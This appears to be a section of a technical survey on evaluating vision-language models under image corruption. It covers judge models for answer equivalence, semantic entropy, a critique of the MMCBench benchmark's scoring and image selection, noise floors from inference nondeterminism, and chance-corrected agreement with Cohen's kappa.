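### Classifiers trained on answer equivalence

Before large judge models were common, researchers trained small classifiers for this task. Bulian, Buck and colleagues collected over 23,000 human ratings of answers to reading comprehension questions for *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). Raters compared a system's answer with a reference and accepted it if it kept all the relevant information and added nothing misleading or superfluous. A classifier trained on these ratings agreed with people on 89.7% of test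 pairs. Token F1 agreed with them on 76.0%, or 82.9% with a tuned threshold.

On one set of answers, showing the classifier the question as well as the two answers raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%. The question can affect whether two answers mean the same. For example, "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" are equivalent only if the question asks about teachers.

The raters' definition is directional because the second answer may add relevant information but may not omit any. A classifier trained on it can give a different result if the two answers are swapped. Bulian and colleagues also tested a symmetrical version, which agreed with the ratings less often (84.6%). But those ratings were directional, so the drop doesn't mean a symmetrical classifier would be worse for agreement scores.

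These classifiers make errors that matter for corrupted images. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that theirs generally accepts answers with more specific details, which may be invented. *CFMatch* (2024) examined the 16.2% of cases in which its classifier disagreed with human judgments. In most of them, the classifier had accepted an irrelevant answer. For example, it treated "Vietnam War" and "Colonel Charlie Beckwith" as equivalent.

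### Grouping many answers by meaning

With several corrupted copies of an image, a tester can also pool all the answers, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and measure how widely they spread. Farquhar and colleagues call this measure semantic entropy. If $n_j$ of $M$ answers fall into group $j$, and there are $G$ groups, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{n_j}{M}\ln\frac{n_j}{M}$$

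Suppose a model describes ten corrupted copies of the road scene. Seven answers mean that two people are crossing, two mean that three people are crossing, and one means that the road is empty. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

It would be 0 if all ten answers fell into one group and $\ln 10$, or 2.30, if each had its own group.

Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which group contains the clean answer. The agreement score is 0.7 if the clean answer was "two people" and 0.1 if it was "an empty road", but the semantic entropy is 0.80 in both cases. If a model gives the same answer on all ten corrupted copies, but that answer differs from its clean answer, the semantic entropy and the agreement score are both 0.

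Farquhar and colleagues asked a model the same question ten times, with no corruption of the input but some randomness in its choice of words. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the version above, which only counts answers, worked about as well. To save time, they compared each new answer with only the first answer in each existing group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A lenient judge can break that assumption, and the groups then depend on the order of the answers.

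Two long captions may agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then asked GPT-4 those questions. A tester could do the same with captions.

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024) applied the method to vision-language models in *VL-Uncertainty*. They showed a model five increasingly blurred copies of an image, each with a reworded question, and used a small language model to group the answers by two-way entailment. If the entropy exceeded 1, they flagged the model's original answer as a probable hallucination (an unfounded answer). With natural logarithms, five answers in groups of 3, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.95, so the original answer isn't flagged, while groups of 2, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 1.05, so it is. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a test with free-form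 answers, repeated sampling alone correctly classified answers as right or wrong 72.5% of the time. Adding blur raised this to 77.1%, and also rewording the questions raised it to 82.1%.

Rewording the question makes the result harder to interpret, because the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the image. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) varied both the question's wording and the noise in the image, then grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common question wording in a group accounted for 54.3% of its answers on average, and the most common noisy copy of the image accounted for 38.8%. The groups matched the wording more closely than the noise, so an agreement score for corrupted images should keep the question fixed.

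Huy and colleagues' own method adds noise only to the image and also considers how far apart the groups are in meaning. It picks a typical answer $p_k$ from each group, gives the group a weight $w_k$ equal to its share of the answers, and adds up the distances $d$ between the typical answers:

$$U=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

In the 7, 2 and 1 case, $U$ is 0.46 if all distances are 1. If the distance between the groups of 7 and 2 is only 0.2 because their answers are close in meaning, $U$ falls to 0.24. Using distances suits free-form answers, since "bag" and "pouch" differ less than "bag" and "dog". The score depends on the model that measures the distances.

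### Errors that a judge repairs and errors that it adds

Judges are most useful when two answers use different words for the same thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same in context but have a token F1 of 0. Judges can also reject loose associations that embeddings accept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, an embedding model tended to accept answers such as "loyalty" when the target concept was "dog". Of 2,469 answers, embeddings counted 29.6% as matches, the judge 24.3% and exact matching 22.0%. Exact matching agreed with the judge on 97.6% of these answers, so a judge may add little when answers are only a word or two long.

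The most worrying new error is leniency towards vague answers. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) showed models an image with a caption that described a different scene. GPT-5.4-mini read each model's answer, along with reference descriptions, and decided whether the answer came from the image, the caption or neither. People checked 100 of its verdicts and placed 13 answers under "neither", but the judge had assigned 11 of those 13 to the image or the caption. Many were brief answers on a related topic. For example, the judge accepted "a girl in a blue uniform is holding a banana" as based on an image of a very old woman in blue beside a pile of rubbish bags. If a corrupted image makes a model's answers shorter and vaguer, a lenient judge would overstate how well they agree with the clean answers.

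Some judges mark equivalent answers as different. In *PEDANTS* (2024), the judge Prometheus 2 often marked "No." as wrong when the correct answer was "No". Its developers had trained it on long reference answers, and it did better on longer ones. The order of the two answers may also affect the verdict. A simple check is to run each pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes, though this doubles the number of calls.

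Scores also depend on the judge model. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a small version of Qwen3 with one about 60 times larger, and their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The small one was usually stricter and rejected less obvious rewordings. Even that small a gap could reverse the ranking of two models whose agreement scores are a point apart. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), which used GPT-5-nano to grade answers on transformed images, also warns that results depend on the prompt and the choice of judge. When a developer replaces a judge model, testers need to regrade the old answers with the new judge before comparing old and new scores.

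### Agreement with human raters

*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) provides the closest human check on this kind of comparison. Its judge model scored how closely five answers from a vision-language model agreed in meaning. On 100 sets of five answers, the judge's score exactly matched the consensus of two experts 66% of the time and was within one point 91% of the time. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises larger differences more, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

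Results for other judges vary widely. GPT-5.4-mini matched people on 88 of the 100 verdicts in Hua and colleagues' study. In *Beyond Accuracy*, GPT-4o's quality ratings correlated well with those of one human annotator (0.81 over 49 responses), but kappa for strict equivalence was only 0.38. Some of that disagreement may reflect the annotator's own habits.

Random errors can cancel out in an average over thousands of pairs, but errors that consistently go in one direction do not. The 12 errors in Hua and colleagues' sample were mostly in the same direction, so more data would not have cancelled them out. Testers therefore need to know how often a judge agrees with people, which way it errs, and whether it errs more on answers about corrupted images than on answers about clean ones.

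### What a text-only judge cannot see

A judge model that is given only the two answers can't check either one against the image, so the same mistake in both still counts as agreement.

If the judge also sees the clean image, it can check whether each answer is right. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the judge received the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. It agreed with people on 99.0% of 300 answers (kappa 0.98), and in all three disagreements it rejected an answer that people accepted. But an agreement score is meant to work without the correct answer, which this judge was given.

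A judge that isn't given the correct answer has to interpret the image itself, and it may make the same mistake as the model it is judging. *VL-Uncertainty* compared its method with GAVIE, which uses another AI model to score answers without human labels. On MM-Vet, GAVIE sorted right answers from wrong ones with an accuracy of only 22 to 51% across ten models. Accuracy could be this low if the judge accepted almost every answer, because it would then be close to the tested model's own accuracy. Stronger judges would presumably do better.

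If a tester does use the image, it is safer to ask separately whether the two answers agree and whether each one fits the clean image. *MemDoctor* separates these tasks, and its image check shows the model only the image and one statement, not the question. Separate verdicts let the tester report agreement and correctness side by side instead of mixing them in a single rating.

### Judges in studies of corrupted images

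Few studies from 2025 and 2026 use a judge model to directly compare answers on clean and corrupted images. The closest is *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which changes the image, the text or both. It scores robustness on image questions as the share of answers that stay consistent, and uses a multimodal judge to score captions. Huy and colleagues group answers to noisy images by meaning to predict which answers are wrong, not to rank models by robustness.

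Most other corruption studies either avoid judges or use them for something else. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities, so it only needs to check whether the model's preferred option stays the same. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has GPT-4o compare wrong answers with the correct ones and sort them into types, such as missing a visible object or getting an object's colour wrong. The judge in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) checks whether a model admits that it can't read a blurred part of a scientific figure, and whether it gives a specific answer anyway.

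## How MMCBench scores image captions under corruption

MMCBench measures, on a large scale, how well a model's captions for clean and corrupted images agree by comparing the captions' vectors. A second score compares each caption with the original image. Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark in January 2024 and tested captioning models from 2023 or earlier. The rankings are now of historical interest, but the design is still worth studying because the two scores often disagree.

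The benchmark covers text-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-speech and speech-to-text tasks. In the image-to-text task, a model captions an image. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models in 58 checkpoints (saved versions of a trained model), and their results tables for this task have 38 rows. When a model had several checkpoints, they reported the best one, which slightly favors models with many checkpoints.

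### Selecting the images

The images come from LAION-Aesthetics, which contains the images that an automatic predictor rated most attractive in LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned web images. Zhang and colleagues took 3 million of these images and made two test sets of 1,000 each. One is a random sample, and the other contains "hard" images, on which three older captioning models changed their captions most under corruption.

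The three models were ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base. Each captioned the clean image and 15 corrupted copies, one for each ImageNet-C corruption at severity 3 of 5. If $G$ is the set of three captioners, $e$ is a text encoder and all captions have equal weight, an image's inconsistency score is

$$h(I)=1-\frac{1}{45}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\cos\big(e(g(I)),\,e(g(T_{c,3}(I)))\big)$$

The 1,000 images with the highest scores, out of 3 million, became the hard set. Scoring all 3 million takes 144 million captions (16 versions of each image, three captioners), which probably explains why Zhang and colleagues chose small, old captioners. The choice has side effects because all three also appear in the rankings.

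### The corruptions and the instruction

Zhang and colleagues corrupted each of the 2,000 images with software filters from two public libraries. They count 29 types, but the list in the paper has only 28:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog |
| Digital | brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, spatter, saturation, gamma contrast |
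| Arithmetic | cutout, salt and pepper, coarse dropout |
| Geometric | scaling, rotation, shear, piecewise affine, jigsaw |
| Edge | Canny |

The missing corruption is probably the elastic transform, which warps the image locally. It is the only one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions not on the list.

Some of these corruptions alter an image far more than a poor camera would. Jigsaw cuts the picture into tiles and shuffles them, and Canny replaces the photograph with a drawing of its edges. A caption that mentions the edge drawing would be accurate, but either score may count it as a loss of consistency. Some corruptions are also near-duplicates, such as impulse noise and salt and pepper, which both replace scattered pixels with extreme values. A model that handles this kind of damage badly therefore loses points twice.

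Each corruption comes in a heavy and a light version. The paper doesn't define either numerically, so testers can't recreate them from the text alone, but the corrupted images are public. The *MMCBench* repository by the user javyduck on Hugging Face holds four image-to-text files, one for each combination of heavy or light corruption with hard or random images. Using these files gives every tester the same noise and blur, which removes one source of difference between studies.

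All models built on large language models received the same instruction: "Describe this image as detailed as possible." Wherever feasible, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word and makes results easier to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues warn that greedy decoding may not give each model's best output, so they call their results a lower bound on what the models can do. This is reasonable for caption quality but doubtful for agreement. Sampling words according to their probabilities would make two captions of the same image differ more, which would probably lower the agreement score.

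### One score for agreement and one for fit to the image

For each test set and intensity, MMCBench computes two scores from the captions of the corrupted images. The text-text score compares them with the model's own caption of the clean image:

$$S_{\text{text-text}}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{29}\cos\big(e_T(f(I_i)),\;e_T(f(T_c(I_i)))\big)$$

The image-text score compares them with the clean image itself:

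$$S_{\text{image-text}}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{29}\cos\big(e_I(I_i),\;e_T(f(T_c(I_i)))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the tested model, $T_c$ applies corruption $c$ at the chosen intensity, $N$ is 1,000, and $e_T$ and $e_I$ are the text and image encoders of one version of CLIP. The sum over 29 corruptions, multiplied by 100, gives a nominal maximum of 2,900. MMCBench compares texts with a Sentence-T5 encoder in its speech tasks, but it uses CLIP's text encoder for image captions. That encoder's trouble with negation therefore affects both scores.

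Each model gets four numbers per score, one for each combination of image set (hard or random) and corruption level (heavy or light). Zhang and colleagues rank models by the plain average of the four. A full run needs 116,000 captions of corrupted images per model, plus 2,000 captions of clean images for the text-text score.

Dividing the totals by 2,900 turns them back into average cosines. The 38 models' text-text totals run from 1,258.5 to 2,224.5, or average cosines of 0.43 to 0.77. Their image-text totals run from 441.75 to 857.25, or 0.15 to 0.30.

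A model could in principle reach 2,900 on the text-text score by writing the same caption every time. Models can't reach 2,900 on the image-text score, because CLIP is trained to score the right caption for an image above the wrong ones, which doesn't require a cosine near 1. The best image-text result in any of the four conditions was 887, an average cosine of 0.31. The top model's 857 is therefore close to the highest values on this scale and doesn't mean that it failed on most images. Small gaps also matter more on the image-text score, where the first and twentieth models are 106 points apart, or 0.037 in average cosine.

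The total is a mean, so it doesn't show which corruptions lowered a model's score. Zhang and colleagues publish a chart with one value per corruption for five models, scaled so that the best model gets 1, but the main tables give only totals.

### What the image-text score adds

Zhang and colleagues note that a model whose captions are consistently poor may still get a high text-text score, because that score measures only agreement between captions. So they put the image-text score first wherever a suitable model for comparing images with text exists.

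An invented example shows how the image-text score helps. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, Model A writes "A dog on a sofa" for the clean image and all 29 corrupted copies. Its text-text cosine is 1 every time, for a perfect score of 2,900. If CLIP gives the caption a cosine of 0.18 with the photograph, its image-text score is 522. Model B writes "A cat on a sofa" for the clean image and "A cat lying on a couch" for the copies. With a text-text cosine of 0.90 and an image-text cosine of 0.29, it scores 2,610 and 841. Model B scores well above Model A on fit to the image, despite its lower agreement score.

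The image-text score is only a partial remedy, partly because it mixes robustness with general captioning skill. MMCBench doesn't report how well each model's clean caption fits the clean image, so readers can't calculate how much of that fit a corruption removed. Comparing the light and heavy corruption results gives a rough idea. On random images, CogVLM, the top-ranked model, fell from 886 under light corruption to 841 under heavy corruption, a loss of 5.1%. Multimodal-GPT, which ranked 35th of 38, fell from 575 to 547, a loss of 4.9%. The two were about equally robust in relative terms, and most of the gap between them was there from the start. Testers could fix this by also computing the cosine similarity between the clean image and the clean caption, and reporting the drop from it.

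The second reason is that the score inherits CLIP's weaknesses, possibly including a bias towards these test images. According to LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14*, the scoring model was trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. LAION-Aesthetics also comes from LAION-5B, so CLIP probably saw many of the test images and their web captions during training. That could favour models whose captions read like web captions. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this.

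The method needs a good model for comparing input and output. For speech, Zhang and colleagues tried CLAP, an equivalent of CLIP for sound, but dropped it because its training data was mostly made for classifying sounds, not for speech. MMCBench therefore scores the two speech tasks only on agreement and does not check whether the speech or transcript was right.

### How far the two rankings agree

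The two scores give fairly similar rankings overall, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across the 38 rows, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But much of this agreement comes from weak models that do badly on both scores. Among the 20 models with the highest image-text scores, the rank correlation is only 0.33, so the two scores rank the good models quite differently.

| Model (language model) | Image-text cosine | Rank | Text-text cosine | Rank |
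|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM (Vicuna 7B) | 0.296 | 1 | 0.687 | 21 |
| ShareGPT4V (Vicuna 7B) | 0.277 | 3 | 0.693 | 20 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 0.275 | 5 | 0.767 | 1 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 13B) | 0.271 | 9 | 0.681 | 22 |
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5 XL) | 0.259 | 20 | 0.753 | 4 |
| mPLUG-Owl (LLaMA 7B) | 0.248 | 23 | 0.718 | 12 |
| MiniGPT v2 (LLaMA2 7B) | 0.152 | 38 | 0.434 | 38 |

CogVLM's captions of corrupted images matched the original images better than any other model's. But 20 models had a higher text-text score, which compares a model's captions of clean and corrupted images, so that score alone would have placed CogVLM in the middle of the field. MiniGPT v2 came last on both measures, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images at all.

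Caption length may explain the split. The instruction asked for as much detail as possible, and models differ in how much they write. Longer captions have more places to differ, so a model that writes more may score lower on text-text agreement even if both its captions are right. ShareGPT4V and all three versions of MiniGPT-4 show the same pattern as CogVLM, ranking much better on image-text than on text-text. The length explanation is only a hypothesis, because Zhang and colleagues don't report caption lengths. LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model received the same instruction and did well on both scores (seventh and second).

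CogVLM's lead on the image-text score more likely comes from what it writes in the first sentence or two of its captions than from their length, since *Long-CLIP* found that CLIP makes little use of the later text in a caption.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain how MMCBench handles captions longer than CLIP's 77-token limit. If it truncates them, which *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) describes as the usual practice, the lower agreement of models that write long captions would come from differences in the opening sentences. A tester could check whether longer captions lower agreement by comparing each model's agreement score with its average caption length, or by rerunning the benchmark with an instruction to write one sentence.

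InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 XL shows the opposite pattern, ranking 20th on image-text and fourth on text-text, but most of that gap comes from a single number. On hard images with heavy corruption, its image-text score was 608, while the three other versions of InstructBLIP scored between 744 and 760. If it had scored 750 there, its average would have been 786.5 and its rank about ninth. Its text-text score in the same condition, 1,945, is close to the others' (1,966 to 2,017), so its captions apparently did not degrade badly. The 608 may be an error in the table, so the model is weak evidence that the two scores really disagree.

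Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a larger language model does not necessarily make captions more consistent, since some models with 7 billion parameters match or beat others with 13 billion. That is true across different models, but four models in the tables (InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and the LLaMA2 version of LLaVA) come in both sizes with the same family of language model, which allows a fairer comparison. The larger version has the higher text-text score in all four pairs, by 20 to 80 points, and the higher image-text score in three. So size seems to help a little, by at most 0.03 in average cosine.

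### Lafite and the text-to-image task

The clearest case of a misleading agreement score in MMCBench comes from a different task, text-to-image generation. The input is a caption, so Zhang and colleagues corrupted the text instead of the image, for example with typing errors, dropped words or paraphrases. One score compares the images generated from the corrupted captions with the image generated from the clean caption, and the other compares them with the clean caption itself. There were 23 corruptions, so each score has a nominal maximum of 2,300.

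Lafite, one of the older systems, ranked first of 27 on agreement between its own images, with 1,737 points, or an average cosine of 0.76. It ranked 26th on fit to the caption, ahead of only Glide, with 482 points, or 0.21. A system that draws similar pictures regardless of the text would show this pattern. Zhang and colleagues single out Lafite's mismatch between the two scores as an example of the weakness of agreement scores.

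Lafite is the most extreme case, but other models also rank very differently on the two scores. Stable Diffusion v2 ranked fifth on fit to the caption and 22nd on agreement, and Karlo ranked ninth on fit and last on agreement. Across the 27 text-to-image models, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.21. A caption such as "a man on a beach" has countless correct pictures, and a small change in the wording can move a good generator from one to another. This lowers its agreement score even though both pictures are correct. The correlation is far higher for captions, perhaps because a photograph limits the possible correct captions more than a short caption limits the possible correct pictures.

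### What the hard images are hard for

Zhang and colleagues compare hard and random images and conclude that lower scores on the hard set prove their selection works, and that models built on large language models stay more consistent than older captioners. The way they chose the images weakens both conclusions.

On the text-text score, all 38 rows are lower for hard images than for random ones, under both heavy and light corruption. (An appendix to the paper claims that models did "considerably better" on the hard images, but its own table has the opposite result in every row. The main text gets the direction right, so this is probably a slip.) The size of the drop, however, depends strongly on how closely a model is related to the three that chose the images. These are the text-text scores under heavy corruption:

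| Model | Role in choosing the images | Hard | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP Base | chose the images | 1,192 | 1,887 | 695 |
| ViT-GPT2 | chose the images | 1,262 | 1,918 | 656 |
| GIT Large | larger version of GIT Base | 1,336 | 1,878 | 542 |
| GIT Base | chose the images | 1,232 | 1,769 | 537 |
| BLIP Large | larger version of BLIP Base | 1,487 | 1,983 | 496 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | none | 1,956 | 2,275 | 319 |
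| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | none | 2,017 | 2,238 | 221 |
| CogVLM | none | 1,819 | 1,937 | 118 |

The five largest differences in the table belong to the three captioners used to select the images and the larger versions of two of them. This is expected, because Zhang and colleagues searched 3 million images for those on which these three captioners were least stable, then measured the same captioners' stability on them. Part of each captioner's instability is specific to that captioner. The search favored images that expose these specific weaknesses, most of which do not affect a model with different weaknesses.

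Even models that weren't used to choose the hard images scored lower on them, which is evidence that some images are harder for models in general to caption consistently. The image-text scores are less clear. Under light corruption, eight models, including CogVLM and all four versions of InstructBLIP, scored slightly higher on hard images than on random ones, although the paper describes hard scores as significantly lower.

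The same problem affects the comparison between newer and older models. Six of the models are older captioners without a modern large language model: ViT-GPT2 (which uses the small GPT-2 from 2019), BLIP Base and Large, GIT Base and Large, and UniDiffuser. The other 32 use larger and mostly newer language models. On hard images, they lead the older captioners by about 390 points on the text-text score under heavy corruption and 405 under light corruption. On random images, the lead shrinks to 112 points under heavy corruption and 44 points (0.015 in average cosine) under light corruption.

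Most of the apparent gain in robustness from large language models appears on images chosen partly because three of the six older captioners were unstable on them. On random images with light corruption, ViT-GPT2 scored 2,169 and BLIP Base 2,153, both ahead of CogVLM's 2,119. On the random images alone, ViT-GPT2 ranks 26th on text-text agreement and CogVLM 27th.

Some of the newer models' lead may be real. UniDiffuser was not used to choose the images and isn't a version of any captioner that was, but its score under heavy corruption was 410 points lower on hard images than on random ones. Among the newer models, only BLIP-2 with Flan-T5 XL (424) and ImageBind-LLM (420) lost more. On the image-text score, the newer models also lead on random images, by 85 points under heavy corruption and 63 under light corruption. But only the models built on large language models were instructed to describe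 the image in detail, so better or fuller captions could explain that lead as easily as greater robustness.

A tester who wants a hard set can avoid most of this bias by leaving the models that chose the images, and their close relatives, out of the ranking. The tester could also use a panel of other models to choose the images for each tested model, but then the models would be tested on different images. The simplest fix is to rank models on the random images and use the hard set only to find examples worth looking at.

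### What has followed since 2024

Zhang and colleagues planned to keep adding models and to extend MMCBench to video. The code repository, sail-sg's *MMCBench*, lists the paper's four tasks and has no video part. Later work on corrupted images has mostly moved towards scoring answers against an answer key. R-Bench, which Li and colleagues published in October 2024, kept agreement only as one factor in its relative robustness measure. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, introduced MLLM-IC, which tests how well models perform on corrupted images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* examines more than final answers, because a model can keep its answer while becoming less sure of it.

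*CLEAR* (April 2026) departs from MMCBench's approach by scoring answers for correctness. Its test suite, MMD-Bench, applies 16 corruptions at three severities to six existing benchmarks and scores the answers with each benchmark's original method. One of the six, MMBench, has 2,974 multiple-choice questions, each asked several times with the options in a different order so that a model can't gain from favouring one position. Another contains only questions that its makers had checked to be unanswerable without the image. Someone had to write a correct answer for every question, work that MMCBench was designed to avoid, but a model can't raise its score just by giving the same answer on clean and corrupted images.

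Captions are harder to score by agreement between clean and corrupted answers, and *VisMoDAl* (2025) relies on human references for them. According to *SPECS* (2025), a paper on evaluating captions, measures based on large language models have become the standard and match human judgments well, especially for longer captions. MMCBench's image-text score is an older kind of measure that compares the vectors of an image and a caption. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025), which covers captioning, still describes consistent assessment under varied noise as an open research area.

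## Control runs: repeated images, unrelated images and chance agreement

An agreement score of 0.8 means little on its own. A model might score about 0.8 because corruption changed a fifth of its answers, because it changes a fifth of its answers even when it sees the same clean image twice and corruption has no effect, or because it gives nearly the same answer to every image. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know how often the model agrees with itself on identical images, how similar its answers to unrelated images are, and how much agreement chance would produce.

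### The same clean image twice

The simplest control is to ask the same question about the same clean image in two separate calls, and to compare the answers with the similarity function used for the corrupted images. The average is the repeat-run agreement, and one minus that average is the noise floor $s$:

$$s=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f^{(1)}(I_i,q_i),\,f^{(2)}(I_i,q_i)\big)$$

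A model's answers often vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word, is set to 0. That setting should amount to greedy decoding, and many testers assume it makes $s$ zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the answers vary. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the result depends on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch changes that order. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

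To show the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were the same.

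How often a model agrees with itself on repeated runs depends on whether the tester compares the raw text or the extracted answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature 0 on eight text-only multiple-choice tasks. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs, but its extracted answer stayed the same on 95.2% of questions. On college mathematics, the extracted answer stayed the same on only 50%. Longer outputs were less stable, which suggests that captions will have a higher noise floor than one-word answers. Requiring ten identical runs is stricter than comparing two, so these percentages can't be used directly as a noise floor.

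The models in that study are old, but newer ones vary too. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 long text prompts to 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular provider. Each prompt asked for a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. The table shows results for some of the deployments over five runs on one day.

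| Model and route | Chance that two runs give different labels | Prompts with any label change (of 70) | Prompts with any text change (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 13.7% | 18 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 8.1% | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 4.6% | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 3.4% | 4 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0% | 0 | 14 |

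The first column of percentages is the noise floor for extracted answers. If images behaved like these documents, comparing raw text would make three of the six deployments look completely unstable, while comparing labels would give noise floors between 0 and 14%.

Suzuki found that eight of the 14 deployments rejected temperature 0. Four more accepted it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels changed from one day to the next. A tester should therefore mix the repeat runs in with the corrupted images on the same day, not add them a week later. With no label changes on 70 prompts, the true share of prompts that change could still be as high as 4.2%.

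Testers who run an open-weight model themselves can remove most of this noise. Suzuki served Gemma 4 31B with calculations that don't depend on batch size, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. Without those calculations, and with eight requests processed at a time, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts.

Lowering the temperature is a more questionable way to reduce noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. A model that says "yes" 55% of the time at its normal setting will always say "yes" at temperature 0 if nothing else varies. Its agreement with itself then rises from about 0.5 to 1, although the model is no more certain than before.

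### How large the noise floor is for images

Studies that repeat identical visual inputs are rarer, and their results depend heavily on the task. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on the same home videos, and accuracy differed by 7.0 points between the best and worst runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16–37% of the 43 clips received different labels across repeated runs, depending on the configuration. Many of these clips were probably borderline cases. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had several models compare the same image pairs three times and found variability typically below 10%. Gemini's variability was 2.5% for questions about contrast and 10.5% for questions about overall preference, so a noise floor measured on one type of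 question shouldn't be reused for another.

Repeating an identical image may understate the noise in a model's answers. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate street photographs from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as how safe or wealthy a street looks. When the model saw the same file twice, its ratings differed by 0.01 points on average. When Tan saved the photograph at two JPEG quality levels that look the same to a person, the ratings differed by 0.52 points. In a later batch of requests, identical repeats differed by 0.24 points.

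A tester could also repeat the test with each image re-encoded, so that the file changes but the picture looks the same. If blur changes answers no more often than re-encoding does, the loss of visible detail probably isn't what changes them. But it would be a mistake to report only this higher baseline rate, because a model whose answers change after an invisible re-encoding is arguably not robust.

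Tan applied 16 kinds of corruption, including fog, rain and a narrower field of view, to 150 photographs and had Qwen2.5-VL-72B rate them. That gave 192 combinations of corruption and rated quality, each at the strength with the largest effect. In 119 of them, the average rating shifted by more than sampling error could explain, but only nine of these shifts exceeded the noise floor. The small shifts still matter for averages over many images, because 116 of the 119 shifts made streets look worse, so they don't cancel out as random noise does.

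### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two answers can also match by luck, especially when a model strongly favours one answer. Suppose a model says "yes" to 90% of questions at random, whatever the image shows. For 100 questions, its expected answers are:

| | Corrupted image: yes | Corrupted image: no |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image: yes | 81 | 9 |
| Clean image: no | 9 | 1 |

The two answers match in 82 cases, so the agreement score is 0.82, although the model never used the image. Cohen's kappa, introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960, corrects for this:

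$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_k p_k\,p'_k$$

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is defined as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e = \sum_k p_k p'_k$ is the agreement expected by chance. The shares of clean and corrupted answers that fall in category $k$ are $p_k$ and $p'_k$. If a model says "yes" to 90% of the clean images and 90% of the corrupted ones, and its two answers match in 82% of cases, then $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is 0. A model with the same observed agreement that says "yes" half the time on both sets has an expected agreement of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.64.

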